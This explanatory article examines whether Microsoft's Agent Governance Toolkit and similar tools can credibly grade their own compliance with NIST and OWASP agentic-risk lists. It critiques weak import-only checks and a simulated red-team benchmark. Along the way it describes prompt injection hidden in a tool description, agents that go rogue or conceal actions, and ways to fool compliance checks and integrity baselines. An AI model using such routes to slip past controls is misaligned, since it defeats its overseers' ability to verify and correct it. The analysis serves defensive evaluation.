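# Can an AI system's own tooling credibly report its risk framework compliance?

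## What a compliance score claims and when it is evidence

AI agents are programs that use a language model to operate tools. They send email, query databases, run code and make payments, often without a person approving each step. Companies that deploy agents can put governance software between the agent and its tools to block forbidden calls, check which agent is making a request and record what happened. Some of these products also compare their own features with a published list of AI risks and produce a score, letter grade or badge that the company can show to other people.

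Microsoft released one such product, the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, in April 2026, and the release post, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, lists "compliance grading" among its functions. Suppose a team installs the package and follows Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation*. The team runs one verification command. Back come "Grade: A", "Coverage: 100%" and a column of ten green ticks, ending in "PASSED (10/10 controls present)". In its basic mode the command looks only at whether ten software components load, so the team could earn the same A before writing a single rule for its agent. (A stricter mode reads a record from the live deployment.)

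### Who reads the score, and the terms they use

Microsoft intends the result for the engineering team and the compliance officer. But the package also produces a version for auditors and a coloured badge for a project's front page, where a prospective customer may see it. Attestix, a vendor of signed audit records, names auditors, regulators and insurers in its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 (2025-2026)* as the people who would check its output.

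These readers want to infer different things. A customer is deciding whether to give the agent access to its data next month. An auditor needs to know whether a particular control ran throughout the period under review. An insurer is pricing a loss, so it needs to know how often failures happen and how much the control reduces that frequency. A regulator wants to know whether the company meets its duties, and often whether anyone other than the builders has checked. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, with separate parts on vendor risk, testing, auditability, and internal audit and independent challenge. A vendor's letter grade is at best a start on the vendor risk part.

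A *control* is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as a rule that blocks an agent's tool call. A *risk framework* is a published list of risks or practices used to assess an organisation or a system. In a *self-assessment*, the party being assessed, or its own software, makes the judgement. Microsoft's *Compliance*, the index of the toolkit's framework mappings, labels them "internal self-assessments, not third-party certifications". A disclaimer in Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* adds that organisations must carry out their own assessments with qualified auditors.

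In an outside *audit*, someone from another organisation examines the evidence against stated criteria and signs a conclusion called the audit opinion. Software companies commonly give business customers a SOC 2 report, which contains such an opinion. *Independent verification* is stricter, because the party doing the check did not build, sell or operate the system and does not gain from a pass. An auditor paid by the audited company only partly fits that definition.

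A *coverage score* is a fraction:

coverage = items for which the report shows a control ÷ items on the list

The list in the lower half is the *denominator*, and items missing from it cannot affect the score. The upper half also involves a choice, because partial matches can be counted in different ways. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, compared a catalogue of AI controls with the 72 items of a US government framework and found that it meets 47 directly and 25 in part. The score is 65% if only direct matches count, 83% with half credit for partial matches, and 100% with full credit. The same counts would therefore earn a D, a B or an A on the toolkit's grading scale. Saxton reports the two counts separately, so readers don't have to guess how partial matches were scored.

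### Presence, operation and effectiveness

"We have a control for that" can mean three things, each stronger than the last. For a log of an agent's actions, *presence* means that the logging module is installed, *operation* means that it records every action the agent takes, and *effectiveness* means that someone can use the log to catch misuse and stop it.

Presence, operation and effectiveness each require different evidence. Inspecting the installed software is enough to establish presence. To establish operation, someone has to compare the log with a count kept elsewhere. If a payment provider received 10,000 requests from the agent and the log holds 9,940, sixty actions went unrecorded, which nobody could have discovered from the log alone. To test effectiveness, someone has to stage the misuse, for example by having the agent copy customer records to an outside address, and time how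 long it takes a person or a program to step in. A complete log still fails this test if nobody reads it, if the entries omit the address the records went to, or if the alert for a Friday night theft arrives on Monday.

Each stronger claim implies the weaker ones. A log can expose misuse only if it recorded that misuse, and it can record only if somebody installed it, so good evidence of effectiveness also supports the two weaker claims. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one, and most of the dispute about compliance scores arises because people assume it does.

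US security guidance keeps the steps apart. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the national standards institute, the signals intelligence agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Monitoring for unexpected activity is one practice. Validating and securing the monitors is another, collecting and analysing evidence a third, and shutting down unwanted activity a fourth. An organisation could do the first of these diligently and have nothing to show for the rest. (The "super intelligence" of the title is ordinary federal usage now: an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*)

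Product language tends not to distinguish these claims. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, a November 2026 post about a different product, presents a dashboard that confirms across a fleet of agents that controls are "assigned, in place, and holding". "Assigned" and "in place" are claims of presence, while "holding" sounds like a claim of effectiveness. The policies that the post lists for the dashboard concern configuration: which models a team may deploy, which tools an agent may connect to, and which content filters must be on. Separate evaluation tools in the same suite, along with an automated attacker that probes for failures, measure whether a control holds. Both kinds of signal are useful, but an administrator who sees a green row on the dashboard needs to know which kind produced it.

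### The two frameworks

Saxton's count is based on the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, gives its release date as 26 January 2023 and describes it as "intended for voluntary use". According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the framework is meant to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI to manage the risks, in any sector and for any use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the working part, the Core, as four functions, divided into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories.

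| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, accountability, training and culture; runs through the other three functions | 6 | 19 |
| Map | The system's purpose, setting, components and likely impacts | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Testing and monitoring, and checks on whether the measurements are any good | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Setting priorities among risks, treating them, responding and recovering | 4 | 13 |

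Much of the Core concerns people. Govern 2.3 reads in part: "Executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions about risks". A package that intercepts tool calls cannot observe whether that is true. The Core also treats whether a control exists and whether it works as separate questions. Under Map 4.2 an organisation identifies and documents its internal risk controls, while under Measure 1.2 it regularly assesses the "effectiveness of existing controls". Measure 1.3 calls for "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers" and/or independent assessors. So NIST wants someone other than the front-line developers involved in assessment, but that person can work for the same organisation.

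NIST did not write the Core for scoring. It says that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that organisations may choose categories and subcategories according to their needs and resources. Two companies can therefore both follow the framework faithfully but be scored on different sets of subcategories. Even an honest high score does not prove that the listed practices make AI systems more trustworthy. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left ways of measuring that to future work.

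The list is also about to change, because NIST is revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, is therefore an obvious candidate for rewriting. No revised version appears to have come out by early December 2026, and Saxton was still mapping to version 1.0 in November. A percentage calculated over today's 72 items may not be comparable with one calculated over the revised list.

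The ten ticks in the opening case refer to a different kind of list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for ranking software vulnerabilities, released it on 9 December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the ten risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and tied six to named incidents. The post shortens two of the names, which appear in full in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, and in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*.

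| Code | Official name | What goes wrong | Incident OWASP names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions turn the agent to an attacker's purpose | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its scope | |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
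| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution (RCE) | Natural-language input ends up running as code | AutoGPT RCE |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted information distorts behaviour long afterwards | Gemini Memory Attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated pipelines and grows | |
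| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions | |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on its own account | Replit meltdown |

None of the ten names mentions logging, although one of the ticks in the opening case sits beside "Insufficient Logging".

NIST's items are mostly things an organisation does, so one can ask whether it does them. OWASP's items are things that go wrong, and there is no clear point at which one of them is "covered". A vendor may claim to cover a risk as soon as it has a relevant feature. HUMMBL's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page for another governance package, has the headline "10/10 Risks Covered". For goal hijacking, it lists a kill switch with 27 software tests. A kill switch is sensible to have, but it helps against a hijacked agent only after a person or another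 program has detected the hijacking, and tests of the switch do not test that detection. Attestix says that many frameworks claim "10/10 coverage" of OWASP lists. If full scores are that common, they can do little to distinguish products.

### A test of credibility

Whether a passing score is evidence depends on how likely the same pass would have been if the control did not work. Bayes' rule puts this in one line:

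posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what the reader believed before seeing the result, and the posterior odds what the reader should believe after it. Even odds (1 to 1) correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 9 to 1 to 90%. For a pass, the likelihood ratio is

P(pass, if the control works) ÷ P(pass, if the control does not work)

A hypothetical example shows how much the second probability matters. Suppose 1,000 deployments have an action log, and in half of them the log works, meaning that someone would catch and stop misuse.

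A check for presence passes 99% of the working logs and 95% of the broken ones, because a broken log is usually still on the machine. That means 495 of the 500 working logs pass, as do 475 of the 500 broken ones, so 51% of the 970 deployments that pass have a working log. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, and a pass barely changes the customer's initial estimate of 50%.

A staged misuse could replace the presence check. If 90% of working logs and 10% of broken ones pass it, 450 working logs and 50 broken ones pass. That is a ratio of 9, so a pass now raises the customer's confidence that the log works from 50% to 90%. The staged test wrongly fails more working logs than the presence check did, and its value comes entirely from failing 90% of the broken ones.

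A failed presence check is stronger evidence than a passed one. Only 30 of the 1,000 deployments fail it, and 25 of those have broken logs, so a failure cuts the probability of a working log from 50% to about 17%. The command in the opening case is therefore useful to the engineers who run it, because it catches a missing part before launch. It is less useful to the customer, because companies put badges on their front pages when they pass, and a pass is the weaker evidence.

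The ratio also depends on the claim being assessed. The presence check is close to conclusive evidence that the logging module is installed, but it is weak evidence about misuse. A statement that a compliance report is credible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which claim the report supports.

A company that gains from a pass can make it weaker evidence without lying, by choosing which items go on the list, rehearsing the staged misuse, or repeating the test after a bad result and publishing the good one. If such habits let 60% of broken logs pass the staged test instead of 10%, the ratio drops from 9 to 1.5, and a pass raises the customer's confidence that the log works from 50% to only 60%. The final confidence also depends on the starting estimate. A regulator who thinks that one log in five works would end at 69% after a pass on the original, unrehearsed test.

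There are four competing views on how to make a passing report better evidence. Advocates of *continuous controls monitoring* want software to test controls constantly against live data, instead of having auditors sample them occasionally. Critics of checkbox compliance think the checklist items are the problem, because a company can score perfectly on them without reducing its risk. A more technical camp relies on *cryptographic attestation*, in which hardware or software signs a statement that particular code ran or a particular record existed, so that outsiders can check a report without taking its author's word. Supporters of independent verification hold that someone with no stake in the result must do the checking. These groups disagree about whether automated checks can show that controls are effective or only that they are operating, whether a signed record can reveal what its author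 left out, and how independent a checker can be when paid by the company being examined.

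## How Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit grades itself

The Agent Governance Toolkit checks each tool call from an agent's language model against a written policy before the tool runs, then allows the call, denies it or holds it for approval. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in dotnet with the Agent Governance Toolkit* contains a typical policy, a short text file that denies everything by default, allows a list of read-only tools, blocks a list of dangerous ones and limits web requests to 100 a minute. The toolkit can also scan the tool descriptions given to the model. In one of Microsoft's examples, the description of a tool with the misspelled name "read_flie" contains a hidden instruction to send all file contents to an outside address. The scanner gives the tool a risk score of 85 out of 100, and Microsoft suggests that a team might reject anything above 30.

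Checks like these have an advantage over telling the model to behave, because a rule against deleting files holds however the request is worded. But the toolkit evaluates each call separately, a limit that Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges. If the policy lets an agent read the customer table and send email, the agent can email the table to a stranger.

The toolkit launched with seven packages, and Microsoft described it as the first to address all ten of OWASP's agentic risks. The Agent Compliance package does the grading. The description of its verify command below follows Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation*, which shows sample output from version 2.2.0. Details of the command may differ in newer versions. Microsoft's *Releases* lists version 4.0.0 on 1 June 2026, which merged 45 Python packages into five and moved the OWASP check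 into the command-line package, and version 4.1.0 on 9 June.

### What the verify command checks

In basic mode, the command works through a built-in list of ten controls. For each one it imports a Python module, meaning that it loads a file of code, and asks whether the module contains something with a particular name. For logging, the module is `agentmesh.governance.audit` and the name is `AuditChain`. If the import succeeds and the name is there, the control gets a tick. (Two of the ten controls share a module, so the ten ticks come from nine modules.) The command then calculates

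coverage = floor(controls passed ÷ controls checked × 100)

and converts the result to a letter: A from 90%, B from 80%, C from 70%, D from 60%, and F below that.

Each of the ten controls is worth ten points, so a deployment with nine of them gets an A, even if the missing one is `PolicyInterceptor`, the component listed as the control for prompt injection. Although the grade is an A, the badge turns yellow and the command returns the error code that automated build systems treat as failure.

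The tutorial includes a script that uses the letter grade to decide whether to release an agent. It stops the release only for a D or an F. For a B or a C, it prints "review required" and then, on the next line, "clear for deployment". A system that lacks three of the ten components would therefore be released with a warning that nobody has to read.

A customer learns very little from a pass, as with the presence check on action logs, because the command would also pass nearly every deployment whose controls do not work. A governance layer can fail because somebody loaded an empty policy, because the agent reaches a tool by a route the toolkit does not intercept, or because a function is a placeholder with no real logic. In all three cases the named component is still in its module, so the command still reports a pass.

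Suppose 200 teams have installed the full toolkit, and 120 of them send every tool call through a sensible policy. If all 120 pass, along with 76 of the other 80, learning that a team passed raises a customer's confidence in its controls only from 60% to 61%.

The tutorial's recipe for GitHub's automated builds does not depend on the agent's own code. The first command installs the full toolkit on a build machine, and the second verifies that the toolkit's components are there. An empty project should therefore get an A, unless Microsoft's release is broken.

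### What the user can change

Users can give the verifier their own list of controls. Microsoft's example checks for a company's in-house data classifier and its scanner for personal information, which is a sensible use. But the user's list replaces the standard one, and the verifier applies the same name check to each entry. A list with one entry, pointing to the `loads` function in the `json` module that every Python installation includes, would score 1 out of 1, with 100% coverage and an A.

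Someone who reads the full record would notice a single, oddly chosen control, but the badge shows only the word "governance", a percentage and a colour. Shields.io, a public service, draws the badge image from the text of a web address, so anyone can make one without having the toolkit. The image does not link to the record behind it.

The record that Microsoft intends for auditors contains the toolkit version, the Python version, the operating system, the time, the overall score and the result for each control. The sample has no field for the agent, the company or the deployment. An auditor who received files from two subsidiaries would have to tell them apart by file name.

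Microsoft also uses the ten checks as evidence of compliance with laws and audit standards. It uses three for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, four for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and five for the audit standard SOC 2. For the GDPR, the tutorial lists "data processing consent" among the things checked, but none of the three components involved (the policy interceptor, the audit log and the agent's identity) records whether a person consented. Elsewhere in the documentation, Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) lists the absence of a consent management system as a gap.

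### Evidence mode

The command has a more demanding mode. The user supplies a file called a runtime evidence manifest, which the live deployment writes. According to Microsoft, the manifest records

- the policy files the deployment has loaded
- whether the policy has a rule that denies something, or denies by default
- the tools registered with the toolkit
- where the audit log goes
- the state of the agent's identity
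- the versions of the installed packages.

With the `--strict` option, verification fails if this evidence is missing or weak, though Microsoft does not define "weak" in the tutorial.

Strict mode is a much better check because it can catch a team that installed all the components without configuring them. If 50 of the 80 hypothetical teams whose controls do not work have no policy loaded, or a policy that denies nothing, strict mode fails those 50 and passes the other 30. If it also passes all 120 good deployments, a pass raises the customer's confidence from 60% to 80%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

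A strict pass supports the claim that the deployment had a policy loaded and a destination for its log when the manifest was written, which falls somewhere between presence and operation. The manifest does not count the tool calls made, checked or refused, so it cannot establish that the policy governed every call last month. It would also omit any tool that nobody registered with the toolkit. A single rule blocking a tool that the agent never uses might count as a deny rule.

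The company that wants the pass owns the deployment that writes the manifest, and the manifest is an ordinary text file on that company's machine. Microsoft describes no step in which the verifier confirms that the file came from the production system or that nobody edited it on the way. This hardly matters for an engineering team checking its own work, since the team would only be fooling itself. But a customer has to trust the company for the contents of the manifest, and if the company is willing to alter the file, the ratio falls back towards 1.

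### The "signed" attestation

Microsoft calls the verifier's output a "signed, timestamped compliance claim". The sample record contains a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, but no signature, signer's name or key for checking a signature. Unlike a signature, a hash can be computed without a secret key, so a person who changes a failed result to a pass can recompute the hash and replace the old one.

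A hash can detect tampering if the reader got the original hash through a separate channel, such as a public log. The tutorial instead advises storing the hash "alongside the attestation", where anyone who can alter one can alter the other. Its sample code for "hash verification" prints the hash stored in the record but does not recompute it and compare the two. Microsoft also does not make clear which fields the hash covers. If the time is included, two identical checks a minute apart produce different hashes, which seems to conflict with the tutorial's description of the hash as deterministic. If the time is left out, anyone can change the date on an old passing result without changing the hash.

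The word "signed" is probably a slip, because the toolkit has proper signing code in its marketplace package, which signs plugins with Ed25519, a standard signature scheme. Applying the same code to the attestation would at least show whose key signed it.

### A pipeline that never looks at the agent

The tutorial ends with a complete four-step workflow for an agent called "data-processor-v2". The first step is the basic check described above. The workflow stops there only if the grade is F, so a deployment missing four of the ten components would continue.

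The second step checks whether anyone has tampered with the toolkit's own code. This is useful because if someone edited the policy engine to always return "allow", the basic check would still find the engine in place. The integrity verifier computes hashes of 15 source files and of the compiled form of four critical functions, then compares them with a saved baseline. In the worked example, no baseline exists, so the script generates one from the code on the machine and records the integrity check as passed. If someone had already edited the policy engine, the edited version would become the standard for all later checks. An attacker could also edit the engine later and delete the baseline, and the next run would create a new one and pass.

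The fault is in the example script. The integrity command itself stops with an error when a user runs it directly and names a baseline that does not exist. Microsoft could also publish the correct hashes with each release, so that users would not have to generate a baseline from an installation they have no independent reason to trust.

The third step decides whether the agent is ready to move from experimental to beta status. The toolkit has nine promotion gates, six of which apply to this move. They include at least 80% test coverage, no critical vulnerabilities, a trust score of 0.7 or more and two peer reviews. The gates compare numbers with these thresholds but cannot check where the numbers came from. Microsoft intends teams to supply figures from their testing and monitoring systems. In the worked example, the figures are typed into the script: 87.5% coverage, zero critical vulnerabilities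 and three reviews. The script would give the same approval to any agent name passed to it. Another example in the tutorial adds a gate for the compliance grade, and the caller types in both the grade and the minimum required.

The fourth step saves the record and prints a bright green badge after the lines "Grade: A (100%)" and "Promotion: APPROVED". None of the four steps examines the agent, data-processor-v2. The script only prints the agent's name and uses it in a file name, so the agent need not exist.

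Developers copy sample code, including simplified tutorial code like this. A competent team would replace the typed-in figures with live ones, but an auditor who receives the resulting file cannot tell whether the team did so.

### Ten ticks for a different ten risks

The verifier uses OWASP's codes, ASI-01 to ASI-10, but attaches its own names to them. OWASP's names appear later in the same tutorial.

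| Code | Verifier's name | Component it looks for | OWASP's risk under that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Prompt Injection | PolicyInterceptor | Agent Goal Hijack |
| 02 | Insecure Tool Use | ToolAliasRegistry | Tool Misuse |
| 03 | Excessive Agency | GovernancePolicy | Identity & Privilege Abuse |
| 04 | Unauthorized Escalation | EscalationPolicy | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 05 | Trust Boundary Violation | CardRegistry | Unexpected Code Execution |
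| 06 | Insufficient Logging | AuditChain | Memory & Context Poisoning |
| 07 | Insecure Identity | AgentIdentity | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| 08 | Policy Bypass | PolicyConflictResolver | Cascading Failures |
| 09 | Supply Chain Integrity | IntegrityVerifier | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| 10 | Behavioral Anomaly | ComplianceEngine | Rogue Agents |

Codes 01, 02 and 10 each refer to roughly the same problem on both lists. Identity and supply chain risks appear on both under different numbers. Four of OWASP's risks have no obvious counterpart among the verifier's ten: unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, cascading failures and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. A customer worried about attackers planting false information in an agent's memory might look up OWASP's ASI06, see a green tick beside the verifier's ASI-06 and conclude that the risk is covered,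 when the tick means that a logging component exists.

Microsoft nevertheless tells readers that ten out of ten means "every OWASP ASI risk has a corresponding mitigation component installed and importable". The tutorial's table of mitigations contradicts this, because some of the mitigations it lists are in two optional packages from which the verifier imports nothing. Agent SRE contains the circuit breakers for cascading failures, which cut off an agent after repeated errors. Agent Runtime contains the isolation features for unexpected code execution and the kill switch for rogue agents. A team that leaves out both packages should still score 100%.

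The cause may simply be old labels. Microsoft mentions in its notes on lessons learned that it moved the toolkit from an earlier set of risk codes to the current one, and warns that such moves can break things silently.

### Microsoft's other answers to the same questions

The verify command gives the toolkit an A, but Microsoft gives a more modest assessment on the page it designates as the main account of the toolkit's OWASP coverage. The page lists OWASP's ten risks and one that Microsoft added, "Agent Untraceability". It rates eight of the eleven as fully covered and three as partly covered: supply chain, memory poisoning and the exploitation of human trust. On the toolkit's own scale, this would earn a C (8 out of 11, or 72%) if partial coverage received no credit, and a B if it received half credit.

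Some of the "full" ratings also look generous. Microsoft rates its coverage of goal hijacking as full, citing a filter that checks incoming messages against a list of forbidden text patterns. But Microsoft states on its limitations page that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. Hiding an instruction in a web page or document that the agent reads is a standard way to hijack its goal, so the coverage seems less than full.

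The accounts also conflict on whether certain controls exist, such as human approval of risky actions. In the launch post, Microsoft offered "approval workflows with quorum logic" as the answer to the exploitation of human trust. Microsoft's *Agent Compliance*, the package's own page, also lists approval workflows. In the release notes for version 3.3.0, from late April, Microsoft includes human-in-the-loop approval among the additions. But on the eleven-risk page, Microsoft says that no such workflows are built in and suggests that someone might add them.

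The project's documents also disagree about memory protection. The launch post describes several models that cross-check one another and vote. The NIST assessment lists a component, MemoryGuard, as a defence against poisoning. The eleven-risk page reports no dedicated memory sandbox or integrity module. That page is undated and may be older than the others, but the project directs readers to it first.

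A third control, the "execution rings", shows most clearly what goes wrong when documentation is used in place of testing. The rings are privilege levels, borrowed from computer processors, that are supposed to confine an untrusted agent. Microsoft's *NIST RFI* (2026) answers a NIST request for information about agent security. An automated scan produced the answers on 11 March by searching the project's files for keywords such as "identity", "policy" and "sandbox", and rated each question as a yes, a partial or a gap. The scan reported that ring isolation was implemented. On 2 April, Microsoft named the rings in its launch post as the toolkit's answer to unexpected code execution. On 12 May, it announced in the notes for version 3.6.0: "Privilege rings (previously stubs) now enforce real isolation boundaries."

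For at least part of that spring, then, one of the ten advertised mitigations was a placeholder, which the keyword scan could not detect. The scan's sources for the ring claim included another of the project's own mapping documents. Microsoft warned that the scan had not validated the software's behavior at runtime, and told reviewers to attach live logs before submitting the answers.

### The NIST assessment

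Microsoft scores the toolkit against NIST's framework by hand, not with the verify command. The scores are in the assessment dated 14 July 2026, which Microsoft prepared for submission to NIST.

Microsoft states that it assessed "all 19 subcategories" of the framework, but those 19 items are the categories. It did not individually rate the 72 subcategories beneath them, which makes a high score much easier to reach. For example, Microsoft rates Govern 2, on accountability, as "fully addressed" with no gaps, citing tamper-evident logs, access roles and a method for dividing blame among several agents. None of these can satisfy Govern 2.3, the subcategory on executive responsibility.

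Three of the headings do not match NIST's.

| Category | Microsoft's title | What NIST's category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 4 | Organizational Practices with Third-Party Entities | A culture that considers and communicates AI risk |
| Govern 5 | Risk Management Processes Are Defined and Implemented | Engagement with the people and groups an AI system involves or affects |
| Govern 6 | Policies and Procedures Aligned with Applicable Requirements | Risks from third-party software, data and supply chains |

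Microsoft rates all three as fully addressed. Its evidence under Govern 4, such as plugin signing and controls on outside tool servers, would suit NIST's Govern 6 quite well. Nothing in the assessment addresses NIST's Govern 4 or Govern 5, which concern how people in an organisation behave and whom they consult. Software cannot do much about either, so an honest rating would probably have been a gap. The evidence for Microsoft's version of Govern 6 is that the project maintains mapping documents for seven other frameworks, which are themselves self-assessments.

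Microsoft also reports 12 categories as fully addressed and 7 as partly addressed, but its table contains 13 full ratings and 6 partial ones. The discrepancy seems to come from Measure 3, on tracking risks over time. The table rates it as full, but the list of gaps includes it because the toolkit loses its record of an agent's normal behaviour when the session ends. Counting Measure 3 as partial would restore the reported totals. It would also lower the share of categories fully addressed from 68% to 63%, which is too small a difference to change anybody's decision. The error suggests that nobody recounted the table before publication, though a short script could have done so.

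### The 26.67% test

A letter grade based on imports doesn't measure effectiveness, but Microsoft has also published a figure that appears to. In a developer post, it reported results from an internal red-team evaluation, a test with simulated attacks. An agent relying only on safety instructions in its prompt broke the policy in 26.67% of the adversarial cases, compared with 0% with the toolkit's enforcement.

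Microsoft's *Benchmark* describes 60 prompts that the project wrote, in four groups of 15. The first group contains direct commands to do harm, such as deleting a database table. The second contains jailbreaks, which try to get the model to ignore its instructions. In the third, somebody poses as an executive or claims an emergency. The fourth contains legitimate requests, to test whether the controls block too much. Of the 45 prompts that the agent should have refused, the prompt-only baseline let through 12, or 26.67%, and the toolkit let through none. Neither blocked any of the 15 legitimate requests.

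The baseline, however, "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt". It is documented as catching about 80% of direct violations and about 30% of jailbreaks. Its average response time is 0.02 milliseconds, while a real language model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. It seems that no language model was used and that the 26.67% follows from failure rates the programmers chose. Even those rates don't quite match the reported result, because missing 20% of one group of 15 and 70% of another would already give 13 or 14 violations, more than the 12 reported for all three groups. In the developer post, Microsoft described the baseline as "relying on the model to follow rules", which a reader would naturally take to mean that a real model was used.

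The zero is easier to believe, but it is less informative than it looks. The toolkit's agent had permission to run read-only database queries and to read files from one directory. The forbidden prompts asked for things outside those permissions, and the legitimate ones asked for things inside them. The test therefore usefully confirms that the rule was written correctly, and it would catch a stub. It does not cover harm done through permitted actions, such as the emailed customer table. The sample of 45 prompts is also too small to rule out a modest failure rate. If the prompts were a random sample of attacks, zero failures would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level. Real attacks are not a random sample, because attackers choose them after studying the defence.

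The same project designed the prompts, the rules and the simulated baseline, ran the test, and published the result. To its credit, it also published the prompts, so anyone can repeat the comparison with a real model as the baseline.

### What Microsoft discloses

Most of the faults described here are visible because Microsoft published the material. Few vendors publish the logic of their compliance checks in enough detail for outsiders to see a flaw like this one, where the toolkit only checks for names. The mapping documents carry self-assessment disclaimers, and the .NET post includes a warning that the toolkit "does not, by itself, guarantee legal or regulatory compliance". The NIST assessment lists eight gaps in order of priority, starting with the lack of any test for bias or fairness. On its index of mappings, Microsoft asks users to report any mismatch between the software and a claimed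 control, citing the page and the control.

Microsoft is frankest in the lessons learned on the eleven-risk page, where it calls stub verification functions "a recurring root cause" and traces two separate incidents to functions that returned "True" for any input. The toolkit's code reviewer now flags such functions as critical. The basic verify command would have passed both functions, since a component can have the right name and still contain a function that always returns "True".

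Tests provide better evidence about the toolkit than its grade does. At launch, Microsoft reported more than 9,500 automated tests, along with continuous fuzzing, which feeds software malformed input to find failures. Version 4.0.0 added 11 regression tests based on red-team attacks. These tests help show whether the components work as written, which the import check does not examine, but they don't show how a particular company has configured them. The roadmap on the package's page lists SOC 2 Type II certification, which would involve an outside auditor, for the last quarter of 2026.

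An outside review, Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit Assess*, counted 265 open issues and found that one maintainer had made most of the contributions. It also found no cited evidence from production use. A small team shipping a release every week or two would struggle to keep a dozen compliance documents consistent with the code, and that difficulty probably explains more of the contradictions than any wish to mislead.

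The sample output, the record for auditors and the badge all omit the disclaimers that the result is a self-assessment and that it covers only installed components. In the upgrade instructions for versions 3.6.0 and 3.7.0, Microsoft told users to run the verify command to "confirm OWASP ASI 2026 compliance". Two weeks after 3.7.0 came out, version 4.0.0 closed several authorisation bypasses in the toolkit's core that could let an agent act without permission. These flaws would not have lowered a deployment's A grade.

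## The case for continuous, machine-generated evidence

Advocates of continuous controls monitoring would agree that a one-time check for installed components is weak evidence. But they mainly criticize the annual audit, in which people examine a sample of records and then report on the past.

Samples often miss rare failures. Suppose a company makes 40,000 payments to suppliers in a year, and 12 of them break a rule against fraud. An auditor who picks 60 payments at random has about a 98% chance of seeing none of the 12. Software that tests all 40,000 will find all 12 if the rule and the data are right.

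Audit reports also go stale. Schellman, a compliance assessment firm, notes that an annual report may describe a system as it was six months earlier. If a control is equally likely to break on any day of the year, it stays broken for an average of six months before an annual test finds it. With a daily test, the average is 12 hours. Automated tests also run the same way each time, and each run costs very little once a company has paid for the setup.

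The argument is stronger for AI agents because there is so much to check. An agent that makes 2,000 tool calls an hour makes about 17.5 million a year, and at one minute per call a company would need roughly 146 full-time people to review them. *AAGATE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent governance platform built around NIST's AI framework. It argues that agents that improvise at machine speed need continuous, automated governance that is "as dynamic as the agents it oversees". People can still review samples and unusual cases, but checking all of the ordinary traffic requires software.

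### From Bell Laboratories to Sarbanes-Oxley

The idea of continuous, machine-generated evidence dates back at least to the late 1980s, when AT&T Bell Laboratories built a system for the company's internal auditors, who had to examine large computer systems that no longer left a paper trail. Bell Laboratories' *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) gives an early account of the work, and Vasarhelyi and Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018) gives a fuller one. The software sent key measurements from a running system to a workstation, where an auditor could explore them. The designers planned to start with reports that the audited application already produced, which hardly disturbed it. Later they would collect data from inside the application, which was more intrusive but let the auditors see much more.

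This system gave auditors a set of displays to interpret. Microsoft's toolkit instead gives a letter grade to the team that installed it.

Demand for such tools grew after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed US companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. The requirement applied to larger companies for fiscal years ending after 15 November 2004, according to *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005). Testing hundreds of controls by hand each year is expensive, so companies had a reason to buy software to do it.

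*Examining the Potential Benefits of Internal Control Monitoring Technology* (Masli, Peters and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of whether control-monitoring software helped. It compared companies that had adopted the software with companies that had not. Adopters were less likely to report a material weakness, meaning a flaw in their controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go undetected. Their audit fees and delays also rose by less.

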